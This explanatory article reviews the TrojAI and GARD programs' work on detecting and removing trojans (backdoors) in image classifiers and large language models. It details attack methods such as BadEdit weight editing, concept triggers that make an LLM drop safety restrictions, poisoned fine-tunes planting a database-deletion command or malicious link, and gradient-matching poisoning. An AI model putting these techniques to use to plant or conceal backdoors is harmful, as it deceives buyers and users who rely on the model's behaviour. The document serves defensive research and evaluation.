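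SRI reached 0.85 with trigger inversion in the January 2022 round and 0.77 with histograms of the weights. Its researchers also developed TABDet, a classifier that examines a model's final scores on inputs with candidate triggers. It converts these scores to a common format so that it can learn from models for all three tasks together. In related work on BERT, they found that a trigger word draws most of the model's attention (the weight it gives each token when processing the others), regardless of the rest of the sentence.

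### Did shared base models make the trojans easier to find?

In August 2023, weight analysis came close to the best entry's AUC of 0.99 without searching for a trigger. Linear weight classification reached 0.97, and ICSI's layer statistics reached 0.95. ICSI's detector took only about 50 minutes for the whole round.

The evaluators made these models by fine-tuning public ones, which generally favors weight analysis. Huster and colleagues' results fit that pattern. Their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 when they didn't first subtract the public model's weights. Sorting the weights, which discards their positions, lowered it to 0.81, although another sorted version that scaled each model's weights as a whole still scored 0.95.

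The models in the January 2022 round also started from public ones, but that wasn't enough for linear classification to work well. The round combined three tasks with three architectures, and each of the nine combinations needed its own classifier. With only about 23 training models each, many of the classifiers did poorly. Even after Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training data, the average AUC on the holdout set was only 0.77.

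By NIST's count, this gave each classifier about 70 examples, compared with about 40 per architecture in August 2023. The January 2022 models were also less than half the size on average, which should have made their trojans easier to find if spare capacity helps hide them. The shared public models probably made the August 2023 set easier, but something else in how the evaluators built it must have mattered too, such as the choice of triggers or the strength of the poisoning. Matching question-answering models trained from scratch would have allowed a direct test, but the program had none.

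## The large language model rounds of 2024

A trojan can make an LLM produce any text, not just a wrong label or a misplaced bounding box. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI could begin work on LLMs only after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first LLMs whose weights outside researchers could obtain. The evaluators ran detection rounds in April and October 2024 and built a third set of models for testing repairs.

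The models were small for LLMs. The largest took up about 18 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. A model ten times larger would not have fit on one of the evaluation server's graphics processors, which had 40 gigabytes of memory each even after an upgrade.

### A fixed phrase and a fixed reply

The evaluators made all the models in the April round, llm-pretrain-apr2024, by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on next-token prediction, in which a model uses the text so far to give each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. They did no pretraining, despite the round's name. NIST states that half the models were trojaned, which makes six of the 12 in the test set. A detector had 30 minutes per model, three times the limit in the first object detection round.

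When a prompt contained a certain word or phrase, called the trigger, a trojaned model answered with a specific text. The evaluators picked the first triggers by hand. The Purdue team, which entered the round, describes the triggers and replies as random sentences of 5 to 20 words.

Reese and colleagues count 12 training models for this round, but NIST's page for it lists only two. Both are trojaned, and NIST refers participants to the public repository Hugging Face for clean models. NIST describes this as the first revision of the training set, so the other ten probably came later. Linear weight classification generally needed about 50 labeled models, far more than 12, so the round favored methods that don't learn from examples.

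### Why "mercury" gave the trojan away

One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues found that when they gave the trojaned model the word "mercury", it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". Similarly, the first token of a planted reply was often enough to make the model produce the rest.

This follows from how next-token training works. For an example with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, training lowers the sum

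−ln *P*(*y*₁) − ln *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) − … − ln *P*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

where *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token once it has seen the first. If the sum covers the prompt as well as the reply, training teaches the model to predict the trigger as well as to respond to it. The three words rarely appear together in ordinary text, but the model saw them together many times during fine-tuning. Their probabilities after "mercury" therefore rose far above anything that ordinary text would produce.

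That makes detection much easier. A detector can't try every possible phrase, but Llama 2's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so it can try each one as the first token and check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the tokens that follow.

SRI International's team built a detector around this kind of memorization. It splits a sequence of tokens into a beginning *x* and an ending *y* and computes a memorization score:

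*MS*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*, *y*) · ln [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)·*P*(*y*))]

The logarithm measures how much more likely the ending becomes given the beginning. The factor in front gives more weight to sequences that the model is likely to produce. In an invented example, a model gives "laboratory thermometer" a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" but only one in a billion without the preceding text. The logarithm is then 20.6. For an ordinary continuation such as "is a", with a probability of 0.05 after "mercury" and 0.001 without it, the logarithm is only 3.9.

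The ending's probability without the beginning can't be calculated exactly, because that would require averaging over every possible preceding text, so SRI estimated it from random samples. The detector then looked for the highest-scoring split in each sequence and flagged models with suspiciously high scores. It ranked all the April test models correctly, for an AUC of 1.00.

The method assumes that the trigger and its reply are rare text that the model has memorized together. SRI also tested the same score on a benchmark for extracting memorized training data, where it did slightly better than existing methods. But LLMs also memorize harmless text, such as famous quotations and software licenses, so a buyer would need some way to tell this text from a planted reply. If the supplier's model came from a public one, the buyer could check whether the public model had memorized the same text.

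### How BAIT searches for the reply

The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, also scored 1.00. Unlike the team's earlier detectors, it had no list of labels to try in turn. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the reply. With Llama 2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token replies.

A conventional method would have to search for the trigger and the reply together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that this makes the loss swing up and down during optimization instead of settling, so the search doesn't reliably recover either one.

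BAIT searches for the attacker's planted reply instead of the trigger. For example, an attacker might train a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever the trigger appears. The model needs the trigger to begin with "Michael", but it can then predict the next token from "Michael" itself, because few ordinary answers in the training data begin that way. The team proved that, under certain assumptions about the training, the rest of the planted reply keeps a high average probability after its first token, even without the trigger.

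The search goes as follows:

1. Collect a set of ordinary prompts with no trigger in them.
2. Take a token from the vocabulary and append it to every prompt, as if the model had already begun its answer with that token.
3. For each prompt, read off the model's probabilities for the next token. Average them over all the prompts and pick the token with the highest average.
4. Append that token to every prompt as well, and repeat the third step to build up a longer sequence.
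5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary.
6. Flag the model if some sequence keeps a very high average probability all the way along.

The averaging does most of the work. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Prompt | "!" after "Michael" | "moon" after "The" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Why are there tides? | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Name a citrus fruit. | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Who wrote Hamlet? | 0.93 | 0.00 |
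| Average | 0.95 | 0.21 |

"The moon" is a sensible start to an answer about tides but not to one about fruit, so its average probability is low. "Michael!" is a strange answer to all three questions, yet the model assigns it a probability close to 1 every time. A clean model might continue "Michael" in many ways, depending on what the user asked.

Because the averages are estimated from a limited number of prompts, the correct token sometimes does not rank first. BAIT therefore keeps the top few candidates at each step instead of one. To limit the number of sequences, it measures the model's uncertainty at each step by the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* over the possible next tokens, and discards sequences where it is high. The entropy is 0.20 if one token has a probability of 0.95 and another has the remaining 0.05, but 3.0 if 20 tokens are equally likely.

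BAIT's search uses only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients, so it can also scan a model that a company offers over the internet without releasing its weights.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, at two universities in China and Hong Kong, independently noticed much the same property, which they call "sequence lock". They found that trojaned LLMs generate the planted text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

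BAIT depends on the planted reply being a fixed text, because a reply that changes with the question leaves no single continuation to find. A very short reply should also be hard to detect, since a one-word answer leaves almost nothing to follow after the first token. If the reply begins with a common word such as "The", the trojan's continuation should stand out less, because the model has learned many other ways to continue from the clean training examples.

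### BAIT on 125 models

A dozen models is a small test, so the Purdue team also ran BAIT on a larger collection, most of which it made itself. The counts below take half of TrojAI's 12 as trojaned:

| Source | Starting models | Trojaned | Clean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TrojAI's April round | Llama 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma | 40 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned on Self-Instruct | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | 15 | 15 |
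| Fine-tuned through OpenAI's service | babbage-002, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 0 |

Alpaca and Self-Instruct are public collections of instructions with answers. The team trojaned the 55 models trained on them using an attack with two trigger sentences, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and one in the user's message. The training data also included examples that paired only one of the sentences with an ordinary answer, so that neither would set off the trojan alone. This attack is harder to detect with a method that searches for triggers than with BAIT, which does not.

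The three OpenAI models show how little data an attacker may need. The team fine-tuned each on 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned. The three planted replies were the line about Michael, a command to delete a database, and an invitation to click on a malicious link. Because there were no clean OpenAI models for comparison, the results can show whether BAIT catches trojans in such models but not how often it raises false alarms.

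BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other methods, including DBS, the Purdue team's own detector for text classifiers.

The comparison was somewhat unequal because the other methods normally search for an input that leads to a known output, and the team had to adapt them to search for the trigger and the reply at once. It gave them 1,000 optimization steps, a trigger length of 10 and a reply length of 20. At first it counted a success only if the model produced the recovered reply word for word, but all five methods scored zero on nearly every model, so it switched to measuring how much the model's output overlapped with the recovered reply. An average of 0.61 even after these changes suggests that the older approach doesn't suit LLMs, rather than that BAIT's rivals were poorly tuned.

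*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same two averages for a larger version of the experiment, with 153 models, eight starting models and six kinds of attack. Still, in every trojan that Reese and colleagues describe from the 125-model test, the planted reply was a fixed text. The evaluation is good evidence that BAIT works across different models and triggers when its main assumption holds, but it provides little evidence about how BAIT performs when that assumption fails.

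### What a perfect score on 12 models can support

With six trojaned and six clean models, a detector that ranked them at random would get an AUC of 1.00 about once in 924 tries, because only one of the 924 ways to choose the top six is correct. Luck is an unlikely explanation for BAIT's result, and even less likely for two perfect scores from detectors built by different teams.

It is much harder to say how good the detectors are. If a detector catches a share *p* of all trojans of this kind, its chance of catching six out of six is *p*⁶:

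| True detection rate | Chance of catching all six |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2% |
| 61% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

A detector that misses one trojan in five would still have a perfect record on six trojaned models about a quarter of the time. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the lowest detection rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95 percent confidence, which is about 61 percent (the solution of *p*⁶ = 0.05). By the same reasoning, a record of no false alarms on six clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39 percent.

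Strictly, this calculation applies to a threshold chosen before the test, while an AUC of 1.00 shows only that some threshold would have separated the two groups. Both teams' probabilities were cautious. Purdue's cross-entropy was 0.32 and SRI's was 0.28, about what a detector would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 73 or 76 percent, respectively. The teams had few training models to calibrate against.

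The strongest evidence for BAIT in this round is its score on a revised version of the test. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators ran the round in two versions and that the Purdue team developed BAIT during the first. On the second, BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt, with no tuning, which partly makes up for the lack of a holdout set. If the second version contained six new trojaned models, BAIT would have detected 12 out of 12, and the lowest detection rate compatible with that record would rise to 78 percent.

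To show with the same confidence that a detector catches at least 90 percent of trojans, it would have to catch 29 out of 29, or 59 out of 59 for 95 percent. Even then, the figure would apply only to trojans made the same way, and the evaluators considered a weakness in the April trojans serious enough to redesign the test.

### Replies that turn into advertisements

The October round, llm-instruct-oct2024, had 11 training models and 136 test models. NIST describes them as instruction-tuned, meaning they were further trained on requests and suitable answers, as chatbots are. They average 2.2 gigabytes each, compared with nearly 13 in April, so many were probably small LoRA add-ons or smaller models.

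Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators still used an exact word or phrase as the trigger but no longer paired it with an exact reply. The evaluators started with OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers, and used a Llama model to help create a second, trojaned version of the answers. During fine-tuning, the models learned to give the original kind of answer normally and the altered kind when the trigger was present.

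In one version, the altered answer addresses the question correctly and then advertises a made-up product related to it. For example, a question about removing a wine stain might get sound advice followed by praise for an imaginary stain remover. When the evaluators measured how often the trojan worked, they found that the models invented advertisements that were not in the training data, which showed that the models had learned the general behavior rather than memorized specific advertisements.

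This removes the pattern BAIT searches for, a first token that leads to the same continuation for every prompt. The trojaned answer starts like any other answer to the question, and the advertisement comes later and changes with the subject. If all the advertisements began with the same phrase, a modified search might find it partway through an answer, but BAIT as the Purdue team describes it starts at the beginning.

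Reese and colleagues describe changes to the reply in the new design, but the trigger was still a fixed phrase that the models saw many times during fine-tuning. If the models were still trained to predict the prompt, they might complete the phrase unaided, as had happened with "mercury laboratory thermometer", and SRI's memorization score might detect it. The evaluators could have prevented this by training the models to predict only the answers, which is common in instruction tuning.

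The main results tables don't include the team scores needed to test these expectations. The trigger inversion table has two entries for the April round, from Purdue and SRI, and none for October. The weight analysis tables cover neither LLM round.

The Purdue team writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds". This may mean the April and October rounds, or the two versions of the April round, which are the only ones it gives scores for. Even if BAIT won in October, it may have performed poorly, since an AUC of 0.65 can win a round if no other entry gets above 0.6. These results therefore don't show whether BAIT still worked well once the reply was no longer fixed, and its method gives good reason to expect that it didn't.

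October was the round that could have supported a firm conclusion. If half of its 136 test models were trojaned and a detector caught all 68, the lowest detection rate compatible with that result would have been about 96 percent.

### The program's verdict on LLMs

In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues call LLMs a "security crisis". They write that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle. In the same document, they report two perfect scores on LLMs, and they also write in the summary that trigger inversion did especially well as the program's models grew larger.

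The new attacks account for much of the gap. One kind skips training altogether and edits the weights directly. A method called ROME treats certain layers of an LLM as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers *k* (the key) stands for a subject and the layer's output *v* (the value) holds a fact about it. In simplified form, the attacker changes the layer's weights *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

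Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, the attacker's chosen output, while inputs unrelated to *k* produce the same outputs as before. BadEdit, an attack that uses this method to plant trojans, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. On models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, it often reached an attack success rate near 100 percent with almost no loss of normal performance.

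In BadEdit's text-generation tests, the planted reply was a single word, so BAIT would have had no continuation to follow. The mathematical argument for BAIT also concerns models that learned their trojan through next-token training, which BadEdit doesn't use.

Keltin Grimes, one of TrojAI's evaluators, and colleagues edited models so that a concept, rather than a specific phrase, triggers the trojan. In one example, the trigger is the topic of computer science, and the trojan makes the model drop its safety restrictions. Any question about computer science can set it off, whatever the wording, so a detector has no particular phrase to reconstruct. The reply also varies with the user's request.

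Reese and colleagues also mention triggers that depend on the context of a conversation. To find one, a detector would have to search whole exchanges instead of short phrases, and each attempt takes more computation on a larger model.

The perfect scores and the verdict concern different problems. BAIT and SRI's detector found exact replies to exact trigger phrases in 7-billion-parameter models, and the process that planted them made the text far too easy to predict. The verdict covers much larger models and trojans in which neither the trigger nor the reply has exact wording. Traditional trigger inversion had also largely failed on LLMs even with fixed replies, judging by its average of 0.61 in the Purdue team's comparison, and BAIT succeeded by abandoning the search for a trigger.

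Detection is still useful against simple trojans. An attacker might want a model to produce the line about Michael or the malicious link in the OpenAI experiment, and both are fixed texts. A buyer can check a model of moderate size for such replies at a reasonable cost, and a careless attacker might plant one. For subtler trojans, the summary gives reasons to expect detection to fail but no measured detection rate.

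## Removing a trojan once it is suspected

TrojAI focused on detection in most of its rounds and turned to repair in its last year, with an image-classification round in June 2024 and an LLM round that October. Repair can save a flagged model that would be expensive to replace. An owner can also repair a model without first confirming that it contains a trojan, which is useful if detectors miss subtler trojans.

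### Removal without detection

Shafi Goldwasser and three other researchers proved in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes plant a trojan that no one can detect without breaking standard cryptography. Their result is mainly a reason not to rely on detection, although Reese and colleagues cite it as evidence that repair could be practical. In November 2024, after both TrojAI repair rounds had begun, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues made the case for repair in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which showed that a defender can sometimes remove a trojan without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

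Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 47 + 85, pick a random number, say 30, and ask the program for three results:

1. 47 + 30, which is 77.
2. 85 − 30, which is 55.
3. 77 + 55, which is 132, or 32 after dropping the first digit.

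This is the correct answer to the original question. All three results are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error much less likely. This works even if the program always gets 47 + 85 wrong, because most random numbers avoid that question.

A trojaned model answers most ordinary inputs correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore query the model on random ordinary inputs and combine the answers to work out the answer for the input they care about. They prove that the result is nearly the same whether or not the model has a trojan.

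The proof holds for any supplied model, but only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input or to a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows of such a pattern for recognizing a stop sign in a photograph or answering a question in English. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

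### Rejecting inputs, cleaning inputs and correcting the model

The practical methods that Reese and colleagues describe fall into three families, and most of them come without a proof.

The first family of methods rejects suspicious inputs. Peraton's detectors, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, alter clean inputs in many ways and record how the model's outputs change. They do the same with each new input and reject it if the changes differ too much from those recorded for clean inputs. An older method, STRIP, shows why this can work. It overlays the input with other pictures and measures how much the model's answer varies. An ordinary stop sign becomes hard to recognize, but a trigger tends to override everything else in the picture, so an unusually steady answer suggests that a trigger is present. However, a rejected input gets no answer, which is a problem for a car approaching a sign.

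The second family cleans every input before it reaches the model. Boston University's team blurred pictures because many triggers have sharp edges and fine detail, which blurring weakens. In another version, the team converted the picture into its spatial frequencies, removed the high ones and converted it back. Both versions can remove detail that the classifier needs. An attacker can evade them by putting the trigger in the low frequencies, as one published attack does.

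Methods in the third family change the model's weights. SEAM, from Peraton and Indiana University, first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the trojan. It then retrains it on a small set of correctly labeled inputs. The model relearns its normal task but not the trojan, because these inputs contain no triggers.

Distillation also needs clean inputs, which it uses to train a new model to imitate the old one. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's program manager, called distillation "pretty reliable" at removing some triggers, but the final report gives no repair-round score for it.

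SRI's Tele-LoRA is designed for LLMs. It runs the suspect LLM on harmless sentences, and a network with only 30,000 adjustable parameters uses the resulting activations to predict a LoRA add-on that should suppress the trojan. The network learns from LLMs with known trojans. Tele-LoRA saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need to calculate gradients for the LLM being repaired.

Only the third family of methods is meant to remove the trojan. The other two leave it in the weights, so anyone who copies the model without its filter is still exposed.

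### Using a reconstructed trigger

Repair is easier if a detector has already reconstructed the trigger. The owner can add the trigger to clean examples, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that triggers reconstructed by DBS, the Purdue team's search over words, helped cut the ASR of text models from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. FeatureRE, which searches for patterns in an image classifier's inner layers, reduced the ASR to 0.26 percent on standard academic datasets.

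An attacker might try to prevent this by using a secret key to define the trigger, as in a digital signature. The attacker could then produce new triggers at will, while a defender who had seen many of them couldn't work out the rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't achieve this by poisoning labels alone. The attacker relies on training to teach the model the rule from labeled examples, so a defender with the same number of such examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model won't learn it either, and the trojan won't work.

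Kaneko tested this on four LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender both succeeded. With a random key that made the rule hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The proof is of limited use to a TrojAI-style buyer, who has no triggered examples to learn from. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, and it is about reconstructing the trigger rule rather than removing the trojan.

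### Fidelity

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the ASR that the repair removed by the share of normal accuracy that the model kept:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair cuts a model's attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.19 and its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. The repair has removed 80 percent of the ASR and kept 90 percent of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

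A clean model has no trojan to remove, so the evaluators set the first factor to 1 and scored only how much accuracy the repair kept. Leaving a clean model alone scores 1, and leaving a trojaned model alone scores 0. If half the models in a test are clean, doing nothing scores 0.5 on average, so a middling score is less impressive than it looks.

### The image round

NIST published 288 training models for the image round and tested repairs on another 24. The best results that Reese and colleagues describe came from SRI's Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), which compares a network's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. One version determines whether to reject the picture, and the other changes the activity so that the network gives the right answer even when a trigger is present.

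| Method | ASR after repair | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Elsewhere in their report, Reese and colleagues give 0.94 instead of 0.97 for the last method, but it is clearly the best of the three either way. Weight pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights, blocked about as many triggers as rejection did but reduced the clean models' accuracy to only 0.51.

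SRI trained PSMA on material that a buyer would usually lack. It used 288 traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered examples from each. PSMA also depended on suitable reference pictures. In a separate test on the earlier round's models, using pictures from a different domain raised the ASR after repair from 0.18 to 0.29 and lowered accuracy from about 0.97 to 0.90–0.91.

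### The LLM round

The LLM round gave teams much less to learn from. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, there were two training models, one clean and one trojaned, and 21 test models. All were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters or Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The evaluators aimed for ASRs of about 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in the trojaned models before repair, and placed the trigger at a random point in the prompt. A repair method had an hour per model and had no access to the test prompts while it ran.

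For accuracy, the evaluators used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-choice questions on many subjects. Guessing gives a score of about 0.25. These were the best results for each entrant in late 2024:

| Entry | ASR after repair | Average MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leading entry | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.520 |
| SRI, first entry | 0.586 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| NIST's sample code | 0.761 | 0.591 | 0.455 |
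| SRI, second entry | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Peraton and Indiana University | 0.755 | 0.554 | 0.418 |
| SRI, third entry | 0.405 | 0.251 | 0.298 |
| PL-GIFT | 0.583 | 0.234 | 0.224 |

The leading entry's fidelity of 0.52 overstates how well it removed trojans. The leaderboard's separate MMLU averages for clean and trojaned models imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so leaving every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or about 0.43. If the leading entry did no harm to the clean models, its average fidelity on the 12 trojaned ones was only about 0.16. If it lowered the clean models' MMLU scores by 5 percent, that average was still only about 0.20.

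The attack success rates (ASRs) also suggest that little changed. If the three starting levels were equally common, the average ASR before repair was about 0.75, so the entries that ended between 0.75 and 0.77 had removed almost none of the trojans' effect. Peraton and Indiana's entry scored slightly lower than doing nothing would have. They also developed SEAM, which Reese and colleagues call promising, but their entry may have used a different method.

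SRI's third entry cut the ASR the most, to 0.405, but its models scored 0.251 on MMLU, no better than guessing. The trojan may have worked less often simply because the models had stopped working properly. The entry's fidelity of 0.298 is inflated because the formula doesn't subtract the score that guessing would give. If the models started near 0.59, the highest average in the table, the formula counts them as having kept about 43 percent of their ability, though they had kept none as measured by MMLU.

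The image and LLM rounds differed in too many ways to show whether LLMs are inherently harder to repair. For example, PSMA had hundreds of labeled models to learn from, while the LLM teams had two. A buyer's position is closer to that of the LLM teams, so their scores are probably the better guide to what a buyer could expect.

### Harm to clean models and trojans left behind

Reese and colleagues write that repair always reduces a model's accuracy on normal inputs. On a clean model, this loss brings no benefit, so the methods that TrojAI tested are not a harmless precaution like handwashing. SRI's first LLM entry left the clean models with an average MMLU score of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for NIST's sample code. If trojans are rare, an owner who repairs every model will mostly be reducing the accuracy of clean ones. Running a detector first would limit the damage, but any trojan that the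 detector missed would go unrepaired. Reese and colleagues also suggest using a lightweight filter to reject suspicious inputs while the model is in use, then using those inputs to correct the model later.

Owners also can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. NIST could measure the remaining ASR because it had planted the triggers. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the loss of accuracy, and a search that finds no trigger after the repair may have missed it. LLM trojans can persist through ordinary safety training. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

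They call for defenses with mathematical guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, in which developers add noise during training to make a model harder to manipulate. This is little help to someone who buys a finished model. Another form of smoothing queries a finished model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat it by also corrupting the model's answers on all the altered copies. Their own method avoids this problem by querying random inputs instead.

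## DARPA's GARD program and poisoned training data

GARD was mainly concerned with developers, who choose the training data, train the model and decide how to run it. Unlike the buyer in TrojAI's scenario, who received a finished model and never saw its training data, a developer can search the data for poisoned examples, delete them and retrain the model. GARD included research on this defense, although its main subject was adversarial examples.

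### Theory, defenses and scenarios

In its 2019 solicitation, DARPA divided the work into three parts. Theory teams would study what makes models vulnerable and how well anyone can defend them. Defense teams would develop algorithms that worked against broad classes of attack, a task DARPA called the heart of the program. A single evaluation team would build a testbed.

DARPA planned to test the defenses in scenarios that each specified the model's task, what the attacker could change and how much the attacker knew. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world. Every defense team had to work on still images and on either audio or video.

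DARPA required GARD's defenses to help the model give the right answer even under attack, and excluded methods that only detect an attack. In contrast, TrojAI's main goal was to detect trojans.

Each team could work on poisoning, on attacks at the time of use, or on both. DARPA encouraged defense teams to address trojans planted through poisoning but didn't require it. Intel and Georgia Tech led a team that worked on making object detectors resist adversarial examples. Their approach checked for coherence in space, time and meaning, so it would presumably flag an object that changed from a car to a bird for one frame of video.

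Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, said in an interview for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the program had about 15 partners and that universities did most of the research. He also said that practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, but researchers had no equivalent measure for AI models.

### How DARPA planned to score defenses

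DARPA's two main measures compare four accuracies:

- *N* is the model's accuracy with no attack.
- *P* is its accuracy under attack with no defense.
- *B* is its accuracy under attack with an existing defense.
- *M* is its accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is (*M* − *P*)/(*N* − *P*), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is (*M* − *P*)/(*B* − *P*), the ratio of the new defense's gain to the existing defense's.

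In an early test in Armory, the testbed that GARD produced, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93 to 6 percent when the attacker added the same faint pattern to every picture. DARPA wanted a DFOM above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. For this classifier, those goals would require accuracies of about 32, 67 and 89 percent under attack.

DARPA's third-phase goal for DIBD was 3 for images but 100 for sound and video. A defense can recover at most all of the lost accuracy, so a score of 100 is possible only if the existing defense recovers 1 percent or less. DARPA evidently expected existing defenses for sound and video to recover almost none.

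Some baseline defenses for images did not reduce the success of attacks. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* covers patches that make an object detector report an object of the attacker's choice. One attack succeeded on 99 percent of 100 test pictures, with or without the baseline defense. Another succeeded 56 percent of the time without the defense and 61 percent with it. DIBD cannot be calculated when a baseline defense recovers nothing, because the formula would divide by zero.

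The two measures suit trojans only if they use accuracy on triggered inputs, because a trojan barely lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Armory has separate measures for poisoning.

### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

DARPA (2021) announced the public release of GARD's tools. Draper explained that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is for people who build AI systems, while Armory is for people who test them. ART, a library of attacks and defenses with IBM among its main developers, predates GARD. Armory, from Two Six Technologies, runs ART's attacks on a chosen model and dataset and scores the results. MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios, and Google Research supplied training material.

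Armory's *Scenarios* lists ten scenarios on adversarial examples and five on poisoning. That doesn't reveal how DARPA divided the money, but it fits the emphasis in the solicitation. The poisoning scenarios are:

| Scenario | What the attacker does to the training data | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Adds a trigger to pictures or sounds and changes their labels | The trigger causes a chosen error |
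| Clean-label | Adds a trigger to examples of the target class and weakens their natural features | The trigger causes a chosen error |
| Sleeper Agent | Makes faint changes without showing the trigger | The trigger causes a chosen error |
| Witches' Brew | Makes faint changes, with no trigger at all | The model misclassifies a few preselected pictures |
| Object detection | Adds a trigger and changes the labels or boxes | Objects change class, disappear or appear |

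The datasets include German traffic signs, aerial photographs, spoken commands and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The triggers in the Armory repository include bullet holes, a peace sign and a copyright mark for pictures, and a whistle and clapping for sound.

Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent use a technique called gradient matching. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a truck as a ship. Training on that photograph with the label "ship" would change the weights in some direction *g*. The attacker instead takes real pictures of ships and adjusts their pixels slightly until training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction, *h*. The adjustments minimize

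1 − (*g*·*h*)/(|*g*||*h*|)

which is 0 when the two directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles. The altered pictures still look like ships and have the correct label, and the truck never appears in the training data.

### Running a poisoning test

Armory's *Poisoning* explains how the tests work. For a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, a test could go as follows:

1. Choose the network, the trigger, a source class such as trucks and a target class such as ships.
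2. Choose a share of the truck pictures to poison. Put the trigger on them and change their labels to "ship".
3. To test a filter, run it on the poisoned dataset and delete the examples it flags. If the filter needs a trained network, Armory by default trains a copy of the network under test.
4. Train the network on the remaining data.
5. Measure its accuracy on clean test pictures, both overall and for trucks.
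6. Put the trigger on the test pictures of trucks. Measure the overall accuracy again, along with the ASR, which here is the share of trucks that the network classifies as ships.
7. Count how many poisoned and clean training examples the filter removed.

The same test without a filter shows how well the attack works with no defense. Armory can also run a "perfect filter", which removes exactly the poisoned examples, to show how the network performs when only clean data remains. It also offers a random filter, which a useful filter should at least beat.

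The filter's own statistics aren't enough to judge a defense. If a filter removes 480 of 500 poisoned pictures, the remaining 20 may or may not be enough to plant a trojan. Researchers can find out by training the network on the filtered data and measuring the attack success rate (ASR).

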